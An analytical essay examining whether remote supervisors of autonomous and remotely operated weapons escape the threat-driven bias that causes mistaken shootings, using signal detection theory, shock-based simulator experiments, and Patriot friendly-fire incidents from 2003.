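# Do remote weapon supervisors escape the fear that causes shooting errors?

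## The claim that distance removes fear, and the terms it needs

A remote weapon supervisor is a person who authorises a weapon's attack, or can stop it, from somewhere other than where it strikes. Crews who fly armed drones from a base thousands of miles away are the familiar example. With newer weapons, the supervisor does less, because software finds and tracks the target and the supervisor either approves the attack or has a few seconds to call it off.

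Suppose the software has classified a man on a rooftop as a gunman. This classification is a nomination, and the weapon will attack him in six seconds unless the supervisor, at a screen far away, issues a veto. The man has something long on his shoulder, which could be a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. If the supervisor vetoes the attack and the object is a launcher, soldiers in the street below may die, but the supervisor is too far away to be hurt.

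People often take that last fact as a reason to trust the supervisor's judgement over that of a soldier in the street. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-threat, meaning the prospect that the person deciding will come to harm if the decision is wrong or late, makes people shoot too readily.
2. A remote supervisor faces no self-threat.
3. So a remote supervisor does not shoot too readily.

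Simulator experiments support the premise about self-threat. People tend to shoot more readily, and to shoot more unarmed people by mistake, when an opponent can hurt them. The conclusion can still be false in two ways. First, the supervisor may not be safe, because many people who supervise weapons from a screen are inside the place or vehicle the weapon defends.

The other problem is logical. Even if self-threat makes people shoot too readily, concluding that a supervisor who is free of it won't do so requires the much bigger claim that self-threat is the *only* cause. In the rooftop case, threat to others might also push the supervisor towards firing, because the supervisor is responsible for the soldiers below. So might a briefing that morning about rocket teams on rooftops, or the fact that the software has already labelled the man a gunman.

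It is harder to dismiss the weaker argument that removing one cause of an error should make the error less common, other things being equal. But moving a person from the street to a distant screen changes more than the danger, including what the person can see and how real the people on the screen seem.

### Arkin's argument, which was about machines

The best-known similar argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The first of its six reasons is that robots can act conservatively, because they need not protect themselves "in cases of low certainty of target identification". A soldier who waits for a better look at someone who may be hostile risks his life, whereas a robot that waits risks only equipment that a commander can choose to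 lose.

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood explained that this would let an unsure robot move closer to see whether a gun is a child's toy. Nobody could reasonably ask a soldier to do that, because it would make the soldier an easy target. Wood accepted this advantage but argued that if robots are that capable and expendable, they will rarely need to kill anyone, so it would be wrong to make them lethal.

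Arkin lists fear separately from self-protection, as part of his third reason, which is that designers can build robots without the emotions that cloud judgement in combat. The two are different because a calm soldier still has a reason to fire early, since waiting is dangerous, while a frightened one may fire early without weighing anything. Distance might address both, but evidence that it calms people is not evidence that it changes what they think they stand to lose, or the reverse.

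Arkin hedged his argument. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he restated it as a "first-do-no-harm" strategy in which robots take on risk for the sake of civilians. He also wrote that better-than-human conduct was attainable "but not soon and not easily", and that his own laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation. He claimed that designers can leave out self-preservation, which doesn't mean that a machine without it will be cautious. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has no life to protect, yet it shoots at fast incoming objects without human approval, as Defense One (2025) described. The navy wants it to do so to protect the crew. The people who configure a weapon decide how much evidence it requires before it fires, and they may have someone to protect.

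Arkin did not extend his argument to distant humans. A drone pilot in Nevada resembles the robot only in that return fire from a gunman in Afghanistan does not put the pilot's life at risk. The pilot still has every other human failing on Arkin's list, including "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of fitting new information to what one already believes. Arkin cited it as a probable factor when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

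When Arkin did discuss drone crews, he worried about "numbed killing," in which people who kill from very far away can avoid thinking of the dead as human beings and so feel no regret. He relied on historical writing about earlier long-range weapons, which is weak evidence about modern drone crews, who may watch one person on video for hours. Still, it is a mistake to cite Arkin for the view that distance makes *people* more careful.

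### Four outcomes, and two reasons for a mistaken attack

"Shooting too readily" needs a tighter definition, and psychologists have one in signal detection theory, a method for describing decisions made on uncertain evidence. For any person who comes into a weapon's view, the decision has one of four outcomes:

- a hit: engaging someone who is hostile;
- a miss: holding fire against someone who is in fact hostile (it has nothing to do with a shot going wide);
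- a false alarm: engaging someone who is not a lawful target;
- a correct rejection: holding fire against someone who is not a lawful target.

Two supervisors can differ in their false alarms because one is worse at telling launchers from pipes, an ability the theory calls sensitivity. They can also differ because one requires less evidence before letting an attack go ahead, even if both are equally good at telling the two apart. The amount of evidence a person requires is their criterion, which is strict if they require a lot and liberal if they require little.

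The invented counts below are for two supervisors who each judge 100 hostile people and 100 harmless ones.

| Supervisor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 7 | 93 |
| Liberal | 93 | 7 | 30 | 70 |

The liberal supervisor attacks more than four times as many harmless people. Yet each supervisor makes 37 errors in 200 decisions, and their sensitivity is the same. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

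d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the strict supervisor that gives 0.52 − (−1.48), and for the liberal one 1.48 − (−0.52). Both come to 2.00.

In the model behind the formula, each person on the screen gives off some amount of evidence of being hostile. For harmless people, the amounts follow a bell curve centred on 0. For hostile people, they follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. The distance between the two centres is d′. Because the curves overlap, no supervisor can avoid every error. A supervisor can choose only the criterion, which is the point on the scale above which to let the weapon fire. The strict supervisor has set it at 1.48 and the liberal one at 0.52. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a sharper camera would move the curves further apart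 and allow fewer errors of both kinds.

In these terms, the argument from distance is that a threat to oneself makes the criterion more liberal and that safety leaves it where it ought to be. Checking this requires both error rates, because 30 false alarms could equally come from a supervisor with a sensible criterion and a bad video feed. A list of mistaken strikes cannot distinguish a liberal criterion from a bad feed without a count of the times someone wrongly held fire.

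A strict criterion is not necessarily a good one, because the strict supervisor's 30 misses are 30 hostile people left free to attack. The best criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common real targets are. Once someone has put numbers on these, a formula can be used to calculate it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Supervisors also differ in whether the weapon fires if they do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so it does not fire without the operator's approval. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator monitors it, and it fires unless the operator stops it.

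In May 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described a current in-the-loop weapon, a compact gun turret, in *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. The turret detects and tracks enemy drones and calculates their flight path by itself, and the operator confirms the engagement with one button press. Its targets are uncrewed aircraft, so a false alarm might destroy no more than a friendly drone. This will not be true of every such gun. The US Marine Corps has ordered a prototype of the Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun that presents targets to an operator for approval. Its maker sells it as a defence against drones, but TechSpot reported that the company's own footage shows it switching to ground targets. The company replied that the gun can identify and target people but cannot fire on them without human oversight.

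Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is an example of the on-the-loop kind. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, it finds and destroys Russian drones under rules people set beforehand, without a person approving each intercept. The argument for this approach is that when many drones arrive at once, waiting for someone to approve every intercept may lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire within fractions of a second.

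The same hardware can work either way. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a CNAS (2017) report by a psychologist who had worked on it since the 1970s. The label therefore describes how a system is being used, and a commander can change the mode.

As of March 2026, the US directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a human in the loop, though officials often talk as if it did, and Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed this belief among the myths about the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) discusses a presidential memorandum of 5 June that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

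The same failure to respond causes opposite errors in the two arrangements. If a supervisor in the loop freezes or is looking at another window every time, the weapon never fires, so the supervisor has no false alarms but misses every hostile target. If the same supervisor is on the loop, every nomination goes through, and each harmless person the software wrongly nominated becomes a false alarm. An on-the-loop supervisor can therefore have a terrible record of false alarms just from being slow, without being at all trigger-happy.

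A human operator's approval can also be a formality. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force". That operator is in the loop by any definition, but has in effect adopted the machine's criterion.

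In both arrangements the supervisor judges only the targets the software nominates, and so never judges a gunman the software overlooks. The supervisor can still err by letting a wrong nomination through, which is a false alarm, or by vetoing a correct one, which is a miss.

### How exposed the supervisor is

A "remote" supervisor is far from the place the weapon strikes but may still be in danger. The supervisor's exposure to danger has roughly three levels.

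The supervisor may be on a different continent from the weapon, like the crews in Nevada whose aircraft bombed targets in Afghanistan and Iraq. The premise that a remote supervisor faces no self-threat is virtually true for these crews.

The supervisor may be in the same theatre of war but away from the fighting. In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that operators were flying interceptor drones from protected sites in cities such as Kyiv and Lviv, as Lucy Pakhnyuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*. Russia also attacks those cities, so the operators are still in danger. But self-threat, as defined above, is harm that depends on the person's own decision. An operator in Lviv who lets a drone pass is at risk from it if it is heading for the operator's own building, but not if it is heading for Kharkiv.

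The supervisor may also be inside the area that the weapon defends. The Phalanx is the clearest case. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes it as a ship's last protection when a threat is seconds from impact. Anyone aboard who can hold its fire is remote in the sense that the gun hits targets some way off, but if they wrongly hold fire, the missile strikes their own ship. The argument from distance fails here because it assumes that the supervisor is safe.

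A supervisor's exposure to danger tends to vary with the type of loop, which will make the evidence harder to interpret. The Cipher Brief notes that the US directive permits supervised autonomous weapons mainly for urgent defence of bases and of ships or vehicles under mass attack. The supervisor is likely to be among the people under attack there. On-the-loop supervisors will therefore often have both the least time and the most to fear, and if they let too many engagements through, it will be hard to tell whether time pressure or fear was the cause.

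Ukraine's interceptors may offer a way round this problem, because crews can fly them from near the front, from Kyiv or from abroad. Comparing how often crews at each distance held fire, and how often they were right to, would test the argument fairly directly, provided that the distant crews had as clear a picture and as little delay on the link as the near ones. In Pakhnyuk's report, Fedorov claimed that remote control makes interception more effective, reduces the risk to operators and makes it easier to grow in numbers, but he did not claim that it reduces mistaken engagements.

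## How danger to the shooter changes shooting decisions

In a simulator, an experimenter can put the same person in danger in one session and out of danger in the next, while showing the same kinds of suspect in both. The danger has to be mild, and the experiments described here used plastic bullets, electric shocks and an electric knife. They therefore indicate the direction of the effect in real danger more reliably than its size.

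It also matters which errors hurt the shooter. If shooters feel pain only when they fail to shoot someone they should have shot, they may shoot more readily to avoid pain, whether or not they are frightened.

### Plastic bullets

In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 police officers on video scenes in which suspects suddenly appeared. Some suspects fired a gun, while others had no gun and surrendered. In one session a cannon beside the screen could fire small plastic bullets at the officers, and in the other it was off. With the cannon on, the officers were more inclined to shoot, and they shot more of the surrendering suspects.

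*The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment in the newsletter Tactical Science, reports that the officers had served for about 15 years on average and faced 48 suspects in each session. The cannon pointed at their legs and hit each officer five to seven times. With the cannon on, false alarms rose from about 12% to about 18%. When the suspect had a gun, officers fired after 467 milliseconds with the cannon on and 493 with it off. The cannon fired only on trials with an armed suspect, so officers were never hit for shooting a suspect who was surrendering.

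The extra false alarms could reflect a greater readiness to shoot (a more liberal criterion) or a poorer ability to tell armed from unarmed suspects (lower sensitivity). If sensitivity stayed the same, hits must also have risen, but only slightly. For an officer who already shot 95% of armed suspects, a criterion shift that raised false alarms from 12% to 18% would raise hits only to about 97%. A rise that small could easily go undetected in a few dozen trials per officer. The paper's interpretation, a bias towards shooting, is probably right, since the officers still dealt with armed suspects well and did so faster, though a slight drop in sensitivity is also harder to rule out.

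Twenty of the officers wore an eye tracker. They looked at suspects just as soon with the cannon on as with it off, and looked at surrendering suspects for about as long. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on what they expected and less on what they saw. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that good shooting decisions usually go with quick and precise looking, so finding no difference in gaze is informative. But these suspects jumped out from behind objects, which left officers little time to look anywhere else.

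Whether the cannon was on or off, the officers fired their mistaken shots about 100 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, so they had probably started to fire before they could take in whether the suspect had a gun. Many of them said that with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot. Removing the danger by switching off the cannon cut the rate of mistaken shootings by about a third, from 18% to 12%.

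### Fear and cost

The cannon's effect has two plausible explanations, which match Arkin's distinction between fear and self-protection. According to the fear explanation, a threat prepares the body for defensive action, which is then hard to hold back when the suspect turns out to be harmless. According to the self-protection explanation, the officers knew that an armed suspect could hurt them and a surrendering one couldn't, so they required less evidence before shooting, which they could have done calmly.

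Outside the laboratory, an officer who waits to shoot can be killed. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, a paper about training police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits to see the gun come up will therefore tend to shoot second.

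The cannon experiment can't separate the two explanations because the cannon both frightened the officers and made the consequences of a miss worse. Punishing both kinds of error seems like a better test.

### Shocks for both errors

In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019), 22 civilians and 54 police recruits did a shooting task in a brain scanner. An opponent appeared in a garage and, after a wait of up to six and a half seconds, drew either a gun or a phone. If it was a gun, participants had to press a button to shoot before the opponent fired. If it was a phone, they had to do nothing. With one of the two opponents, any error brought an electric shock, set to be unpleasant but not painful. This included shooting when the opponent drew a phone, in which case an on-screen policeman shot the participant. With the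 other opponent, errors brought only a picture on the screen.

The threat of shock made both groups faster and more accurate when the opponent drew a gun. It also made the recruits shoot more often at people holding phones. The civilians showed no clear increase in that error, but an increase could easily go undetected in a group of 22.

The recruits' extra mistakes are only weak evidence against the explanation based on the consequences of errors, even though shooting at a phone brought the same shock as a miss. The program kept adjusting the time allowed so that participants would lose the exchange on about half the trials, so they would have received many more shocks for being slow than for shooting at phones.

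In an invented example, a participant who completes 100 gun trials and 100 phone trials is too slow 50 times and wrongly shoots 10 times, and so receives 60 shocks. If pressing slightly earlier leads to ten fewer slow responses and five more false alarms, the total falls to 55. A perfectly calm person who wanted fewer shocks would therefore press earlier. The program would then shorten the time allowed, but because it based the limit on the person's typical speed with both opponents together, being quick with the dangerous one in particular would still reduce shocks.

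The scans offer some support for the fear explanation, but they explain only how fast people fired, not their mistakes. While participants waited for the dangerous opponent to draw, their hearts slowed, and activity rose in a part of the midbrain that controls freezing in animals. Recruits who did the task standing up also swayed less. Hashemi and colleagues interpret this freezing as preparation for action, and people with more of the midbrain activity did fire faster when firing was correct. If this preparation also caused mistaken shots, people with more of the activity should have made more of them, but the two had no detectable relation. The samples were too small for this to be strong evidence against a link.

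In March 2026, Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues published a much larger replication, *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, in which 235 people, mostly students, did a modified version of the task. Both kinds of error again brought a shock, but only when participants faced the dangerous opponent. Participants correctly held fire on 97.13% of phone trials without the threat of shock and 84.45% with it, so false alarms rose from about 3% to about 16%, a much bigger increase than the plastic bullets produced. Correct shooting fell slightly, from 88.44% to 85.32%, whereas it had improved in the earlier experiment.

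Calculating sensitivity (d′) from these averages gives only a rough estimate, because it treats the whole group as one person. Under threat, d′ drops from about 3.1 to 2.1. The criterion falls from about 1.9 to 1.0 on the scale of evidence described earlier. So the participants seem to have become readier to shoot and worse at telling guns from phones.

The cost explanation does not fit these results well. Under threat, participants made correct shots only about a hundredth of a second sooner and shot no more of the armed opponents. False alarms were much more common with the one opponent for whom they carried a penalty. People may still have been trying to avoid shocks, but if so, they seem to have done it badly. Their success is hard to judge, though, because the program adjusted the time limit to keep punishment at about half of the dangerous trials, which may have cancelled out any benefit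 of speeding up.

### Soldiers with shock belts

The US Army has run similar experiments with soldiers who hold a rifle and wear a belt that can give them a shock. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* (Spangler, Gamble and colleagues, 2018) analysed 25 soldiers who saw pairs of figures for two seconds at a time and had to shoot if one held a pistol. In one condition every error brought a shock, and in the other a harmless vibration. Each condition included 64 pairs without a pistol, and the soldiers correctly held fire on 88% of them when the belt vibrated and 84% when it gave shocks. Two seconds is ample time to decide, so this increase in mistaken shots is harder to attribute to a deadline that rewards early shots.

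A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) tested 79 male soldiers in a virtual-reality room. Virtual soldiers walked towards them in friendly or enemy camouflage, with the two patterns blended so that some were nearly impossible to tell apart. Misses and false alarms brought a shock in one session and a vibration in the other. The shocks changed neither d′ nor the criterion, but they made the soldiers fire when the target was slightly further away and lowered their average confidence from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. The effect on firing distance was small, and shock had no general effect on it when the researchers compared only two levels of blending.

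This null result is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of soldiers, because each soldier made only 15 of these decisions per session. If half the targets were friendly, one extra mistake would raise a soldier's false-alarm rate by about 13 percentage points.

There is also little sign that the shocks frightened anyone. On a scale from 20 to 80, average anxiety was 33 after the session with shocks and 32 after the session with vibrations, both in the range for little or no anxiety. However, the soldiers filled in the anxiety questionnaire about five minutes after the task, when any fear might have faded. Their heart rates during the shooting task were higher under the threat of shock, so the belt had some effect, but Cantelon and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may have reflected general arousal.

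Both explanations are consistent with this. Fear can't prime soldiers who aren't afraid, and soldiers who suffer equally for either error have no obvious reason to prefer one.

In *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance*, Forse, Beckner and colleagues (2025) also reported no effect among 25 soldiers on the same task. The soldiers came from a larger cohort in the same research programme, so the result may not be independent.

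The table gives the false-alarm rates from the experiments above that can be compared in this way.

| Experiment | Errors that could lead to pain | False alarms when safe | False alarms under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 police officers, plastic bullets | Misses | 12% | 18% |
| 25 soldiers, shock belt | Both | 12% | 16% |
| 79 soldiers, clear camouflage | Both | 11% | 12% |
| 79 soldiers, blended camouflage | Both | 29% | 27% |
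| 235 recruited volunteers, shock to the hand | Both | 3% | 16% |

The safe participants in these experiments most closely resemble a safe supervisor, and they made mistakes in every experiment. Error rates varied more with the task than with the danger. In the camouflage experiment, blending the patterns more than doubled false alarms and made the soldiers' criterion for shooting more liberal, whether or not the belt could hurt them. A supervisor with a poor video feed might shoot too readily for the same reason. Removing the threat eliminated most false alarms only in the 2026 replication.

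### Evidence that might separate fear from cost

Patton (2013), in *How real is good enough?*, expected people to do better in a simulator when it gave them shocks than when it showed them a life bar or no feedback. Instead, they made more incorrect decisions with the shocks, a pattern Patton calls "spray and pray". According to Cantelon and colleagues, many of Patton's participants said afterwards that they had shot at every target because they thought this gave them a better chance of not being "shot". People can be wrong about their own motives, but this account closely matches the cost explanation.

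Cantelon and colleagues describe several experiments in which participants received unpredictable shocks regardless of how they performed. Participants had to press a button for most stimuli and hold back for a rare one. They got better at holding back under threat, whereas they should have got worse if fear alone made people act.

A defender of the fear explanation can reply that pressing a button in that task protects nobody, and that fear prepares people only for actions that might end the danger. This seems plausible to a point, but it brings the fear explanation much closer to its rival, because what matters then is whether the action helps against the threat.

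The idea that many false alarms are actions people failed to stop has better support. *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions* tested people in realistic military training scenarios and compared their errors with their results on separate tests. Their ability to stop a response better predicted whether they would cause an unintended casualty, while their speed better predicted how many lethal rounds they fired. This fits the officers' early mistaken shots, but it does not show what prepared the action, which could have been fear, a deliberate decision to be quick, or an instruction to expect gunmen.

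Statistical models of how a decision unfolds could show whether danger biases people towards shooting before a scene starts or impairs how they take in evidence once it is under way. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* applied such a model to 659 officers from Milwaukee. The officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic, and the model attributed this to differences in how officers took in evidence. The experiment varied race, behaviour and scenario, but not danger. Adding a shock belt and using the same model could test for both effects of danger, and the drop in d′ in the 2026 replication is a reason to look for both.

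A simpler experiment would deliver shocks only for false alarms, when people shoot an unarmed suspect. The cannon hurt officers only when the suspect was armed, and the later shock experiments punished both errors. If people became more reluctant to shoot, that would favour the explanation that they adjust their decisions to avoid the painful error. If they still shot more readily, fear would be the better explanation, because shooting could lead to a shock but never prevent one.

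### Shooting, pressing a button and speaking

Supervisors of remote weapons press a button or speak a clearance, so it matters whether danger affects those responses as it affects pulling a trigger. The most relevant experiment is in *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012). A suspect approached police officers with a knife, which was plastic in the low-threat condition and electric in the high-threat condition. Officers either fired at the suspect or said when they would fire. The electric knife made officers fire earlier but did not change when they said they would fire.

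The officers also consistently underestimated their distance from the suspect, but by no more with the electric knife than with the plastic one. The paper's interpretation is that they fired sooner because they felt threatened at a greater distance, not because the suspect looked closer. Every suspect in this experiment was an attacker, and officers could be hurt only if they waited too long to fire. The result is therefore about how early people shoot and doesn't directly show whether they shoot harmless people.

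The result fits two explanations. Fear may prime the act of shooting and leave judgement alone, which would be good news for a supervisor who gives a spoken clearance. But saying when one would shoot does not stop a knife. If the officers had nothing to gain by speaking early, that would explain the result equally well. A real clearance is also spoken, but the weapon attacks after it, so its consequences are like those of the officers' actual shots. The experiment never tested a spoken decision with such consequences.

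Replacing the trigger with a button does not seem to protect much against errors caused by threat. The recruits in the scanner and the volunteers in the 2026 replication all responded with a button, and the threat of shock still increased their mistakes.

Other work suggests that people's judgements are an imperfect guide to what they will do. *When the response does not match the threat* compared how threatening people rated an actor with whether they chose to shoot. The ratings predicted the decision extremely well overall but poorly when the actor's behaviour was ambiguous, which is when a supervisor matters most. Participants seemed to apply additional rules of their own when they had to act. An army that asked supervisors to rate images in a classroom would therefore learn only a limited amount about what they would approve.

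The available responses might also affect the decision. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* notes that some laboratory tasks make people choose between "Shoot" and "Don't Shoot", whereas an officer in the field arguably has no explicit "Don't Shoot" option and simply doesn't shoot. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether people decide differently in the two cases. Designers of a supervisor's screen can use either arrangement, with one button for approval or separate buttons for approval and veto.

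### What each explanation predicts for a safe supervisor

The effect of pressure on aim hardly applies to a remote supervisor, because many of the weapons in question aim automatically. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% but only slightly increased decision errors. Automatic aiming may therefore remove the larger problem. The supervisor still makes the decision, but the average effect of pressure on decisions was small.

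Of the two explanations, fear gives more reason to expect that distance would improve the decision whether to shoot. A drone crew in Nevada has no reason to fear the gunman on the rooftop, so it should have no defensive action to hold back. This part of the error should therefore disappear, even if a miss would be disastrous for somebody else. The exception would be a supervisor who becomes frightened for the soldiers.

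If officers fire on thinner evidence because a miss could bring pain, a remote supervisor's decisions should depend on whether another loss replaces that pain. The officers with the cannon off had nothing comparable to lose by a miss. The supervisor in the rooftop example may lose soldiers and have to answer to the soldiers' commander and families. Even a calm supervisor could give those losses as much weight as a soldier gives to being shot, and would then let the weapon fire on equally thin evidence. Experiments that put other people in danger are directly relevant, as are experiments that use rewards and penalties without any threat. A supervisor who expects an investigation after every false alarm but none after a miss should require stronger evidence before letting the weapon fire, however far away they are.

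The two explanations also suggest different remedies. More time to decide, or a control that takes two deliberate steps, might help someone whose hand moves before they have seen enough. Neither would do much for someone who has seen the man on the roof clearly, knows that the object might be a pipe, and approves the attack because the consequences would be much worse if it were a launcher.

An on-the-loop weapon fires unless its supervisor stops it, so fear could lead to too few shots or too many, because the action the supervisor has ready may be the veto. If fear speeds up any prepared action, a sailor with a finger on the button that stops a Phalanx might press it too often and let missiles through. If fear readies only defensive acts, or if the sailor is weighing the harm each mistake would do, the sailor will tend to let the gun fire. The simulator experiments described here can't show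 which would happen, because participants always had to act to shoot and could hold fire by doing nothing.

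## What distance removes and what it leaves

The argument from distance depends on the remote supervisor facing no self-threat. Some supervisors work within the enemy's reach, but that danger counts as self-threat only if their decision about a target affects their own safety.

### Crews on another continent

Distance removes most of the physical danger for drone crews based in the United States. Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, called their risk of bodily injury "extremely low", and arguably lower than the risk to ordinary US citizens. The bases are heavily guarded, and enemies who have attacked targets on US soil have typically chosen civilians. Some risk remains because attacking a drone base would be a propaganda coup for an armed group, but a crew can't reduce that risk by shooting sooner at someone in Afghanistan.

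Sparrow attributed this safety partly to the weakness of the enemies the US had used drones against. An enemy with cruise missiles would probably aim them at the bases, and crews would then need physical courage to report for work. Janitors would need it too, as he pointed out, because the danger would come from being on the base. A pilot would face self-threat only if the drone could counter the danger, for example by destroying a missile launcher before it fired.

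Some of the people who operate these drones are much closer to the war. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, cites an estimate that operating four Reaper drones around the clock takes 210 people, of whom 61 work near the war zone. These 61 include the pilots who handle take-off and landing, but the crew that carries out the attack can still be in Nevada.

### Crews in the theatre of war

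France successfully tested flying its drones from home in 2014 but chose to keep its crews in the theatre of war. They had worked at an air base in Niamey, Niger, since 2013, and France began using armed drones in strikes in December 2019. France kept its crews deployed partly because of a belief, strongest in the army, that soldiers may kill because they also risk being killed. Deployed crews are also available day and night, which means the air force needs fewer of them.

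Jeangène Vilmer, who interviewed French crews in 2020, argued that the risk at such a base is never zero. Rockets or small explosive drones can reach it, and so can ballistic missiles, as Iran had shown when it attacked a base in Iraq that January. But the head of the French squadron said his crews were in the same situation as three-quarters of the French personnel in the region. Like Sparrow's janitors, they were at risk because of where they worked, and a pilot watching a suspect far from Niamey had little to fear from that suspect.

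Danger of this kind might still affect the pilot's decision if fear makes people readier to act in general, but it shouldn't if people shoot early to avoid a particular harm. People who received shocks regardless of how they performed got better at holding back, which is some evidence against a general effect, but a few shocks in a laboratory are a poor model of months on a base that might come under attack. The French crews thought their arrangement respected humanist values better than flying from home, but this was their opinion of their own system, not a comparison of error rates.

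Most drone crews have to be fairly close to their drones. Only large drones with satellite links can be flown from another continent, and they make up a small percentage of the drones in armed conflicts. The others depend on a radio link. Jeangène Vilmer gives a range of 10 km for the Raven, then the most widely adopted drone in the world, and at most about 200 km for larger tactical drones.

In Ukraine, both armies hunt each other's drone crews, so a pilot near the front may face self-threat in the full sense. If the people on the screen are an enemy crew searching for the pilot's position, holding fire could be fatal. If they are farmers, or soldiers carrying supplies several miles away, the pilot is still in danger from enemy forces elsewhere, but shooting these people won't reduce it. A pilot who stays in one place can therefore face self-threat with one target and not with the next.

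### Crews inside the defended area

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The operators judge symbols on a screen and fire at targets many miles away, but they sit close to a radar that the enemy has good reason to attack.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the screen indicated a missile heading straight for the Patriot crew. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide and chose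 to fire.

The British inquiry described this as self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, called it "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. So this crew believed that a miss might kill them. The danger to Patriot crews was also real. The U.S. Army acknowledged that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery in the same war, though nobody was hurt.

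It is harder to show that danger to the crew caused the mistake. The crew fired under a self-defence rule, but that doesn't establish how frightened they were, and the British board of inquiry did not include fear among the eight contributory factors it identified. The board blamed the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, which left the crew with a poorer picture of the airspace. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. A supervisor who was out of danger but had the same screen, training and gaps in information might well have fired too.

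The danger to the crew's own lives could still have affected their decision to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That would have saved the airmen, but if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the crew.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile, and its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were the target. The operators grew more confident because their reports agreed, and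 the command centre ordered the launch.

The second battery believed it was under attack. But the first battery and the command centre had already made the error, and although they thought the missile threatened US forces, nothing in the summary indicates they thought it was coming for them. The summary doesn't establish how safe they felt, so this is only suggestive evidence that people make this mistake without thinking they are the target.

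Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, describes the events differently in *Patriot Wars*. He writes that radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. By this account, nobody chose to shoot, and the tactical director was at most at fault for failing to stop the engagement afterwards. An army board recommended a reprimand for that failure, which Hawley thought was unfair hindsight.

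Central Command's account describes operators who were too sure of what they saw, and Hawley's describes one who didn't realise what the weapon would do. Keeping operators out of danger wouldn't fix either problem.

Friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, or two out of eleven by Hawley's count. The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory would instead be the proportion of friendly aircraft that Patriot crews attacked, which was tiny because coalition aircraft flew thousands of missions. Friendly fire's share of engagements was much higher because there were so few real missiles to shoot at.

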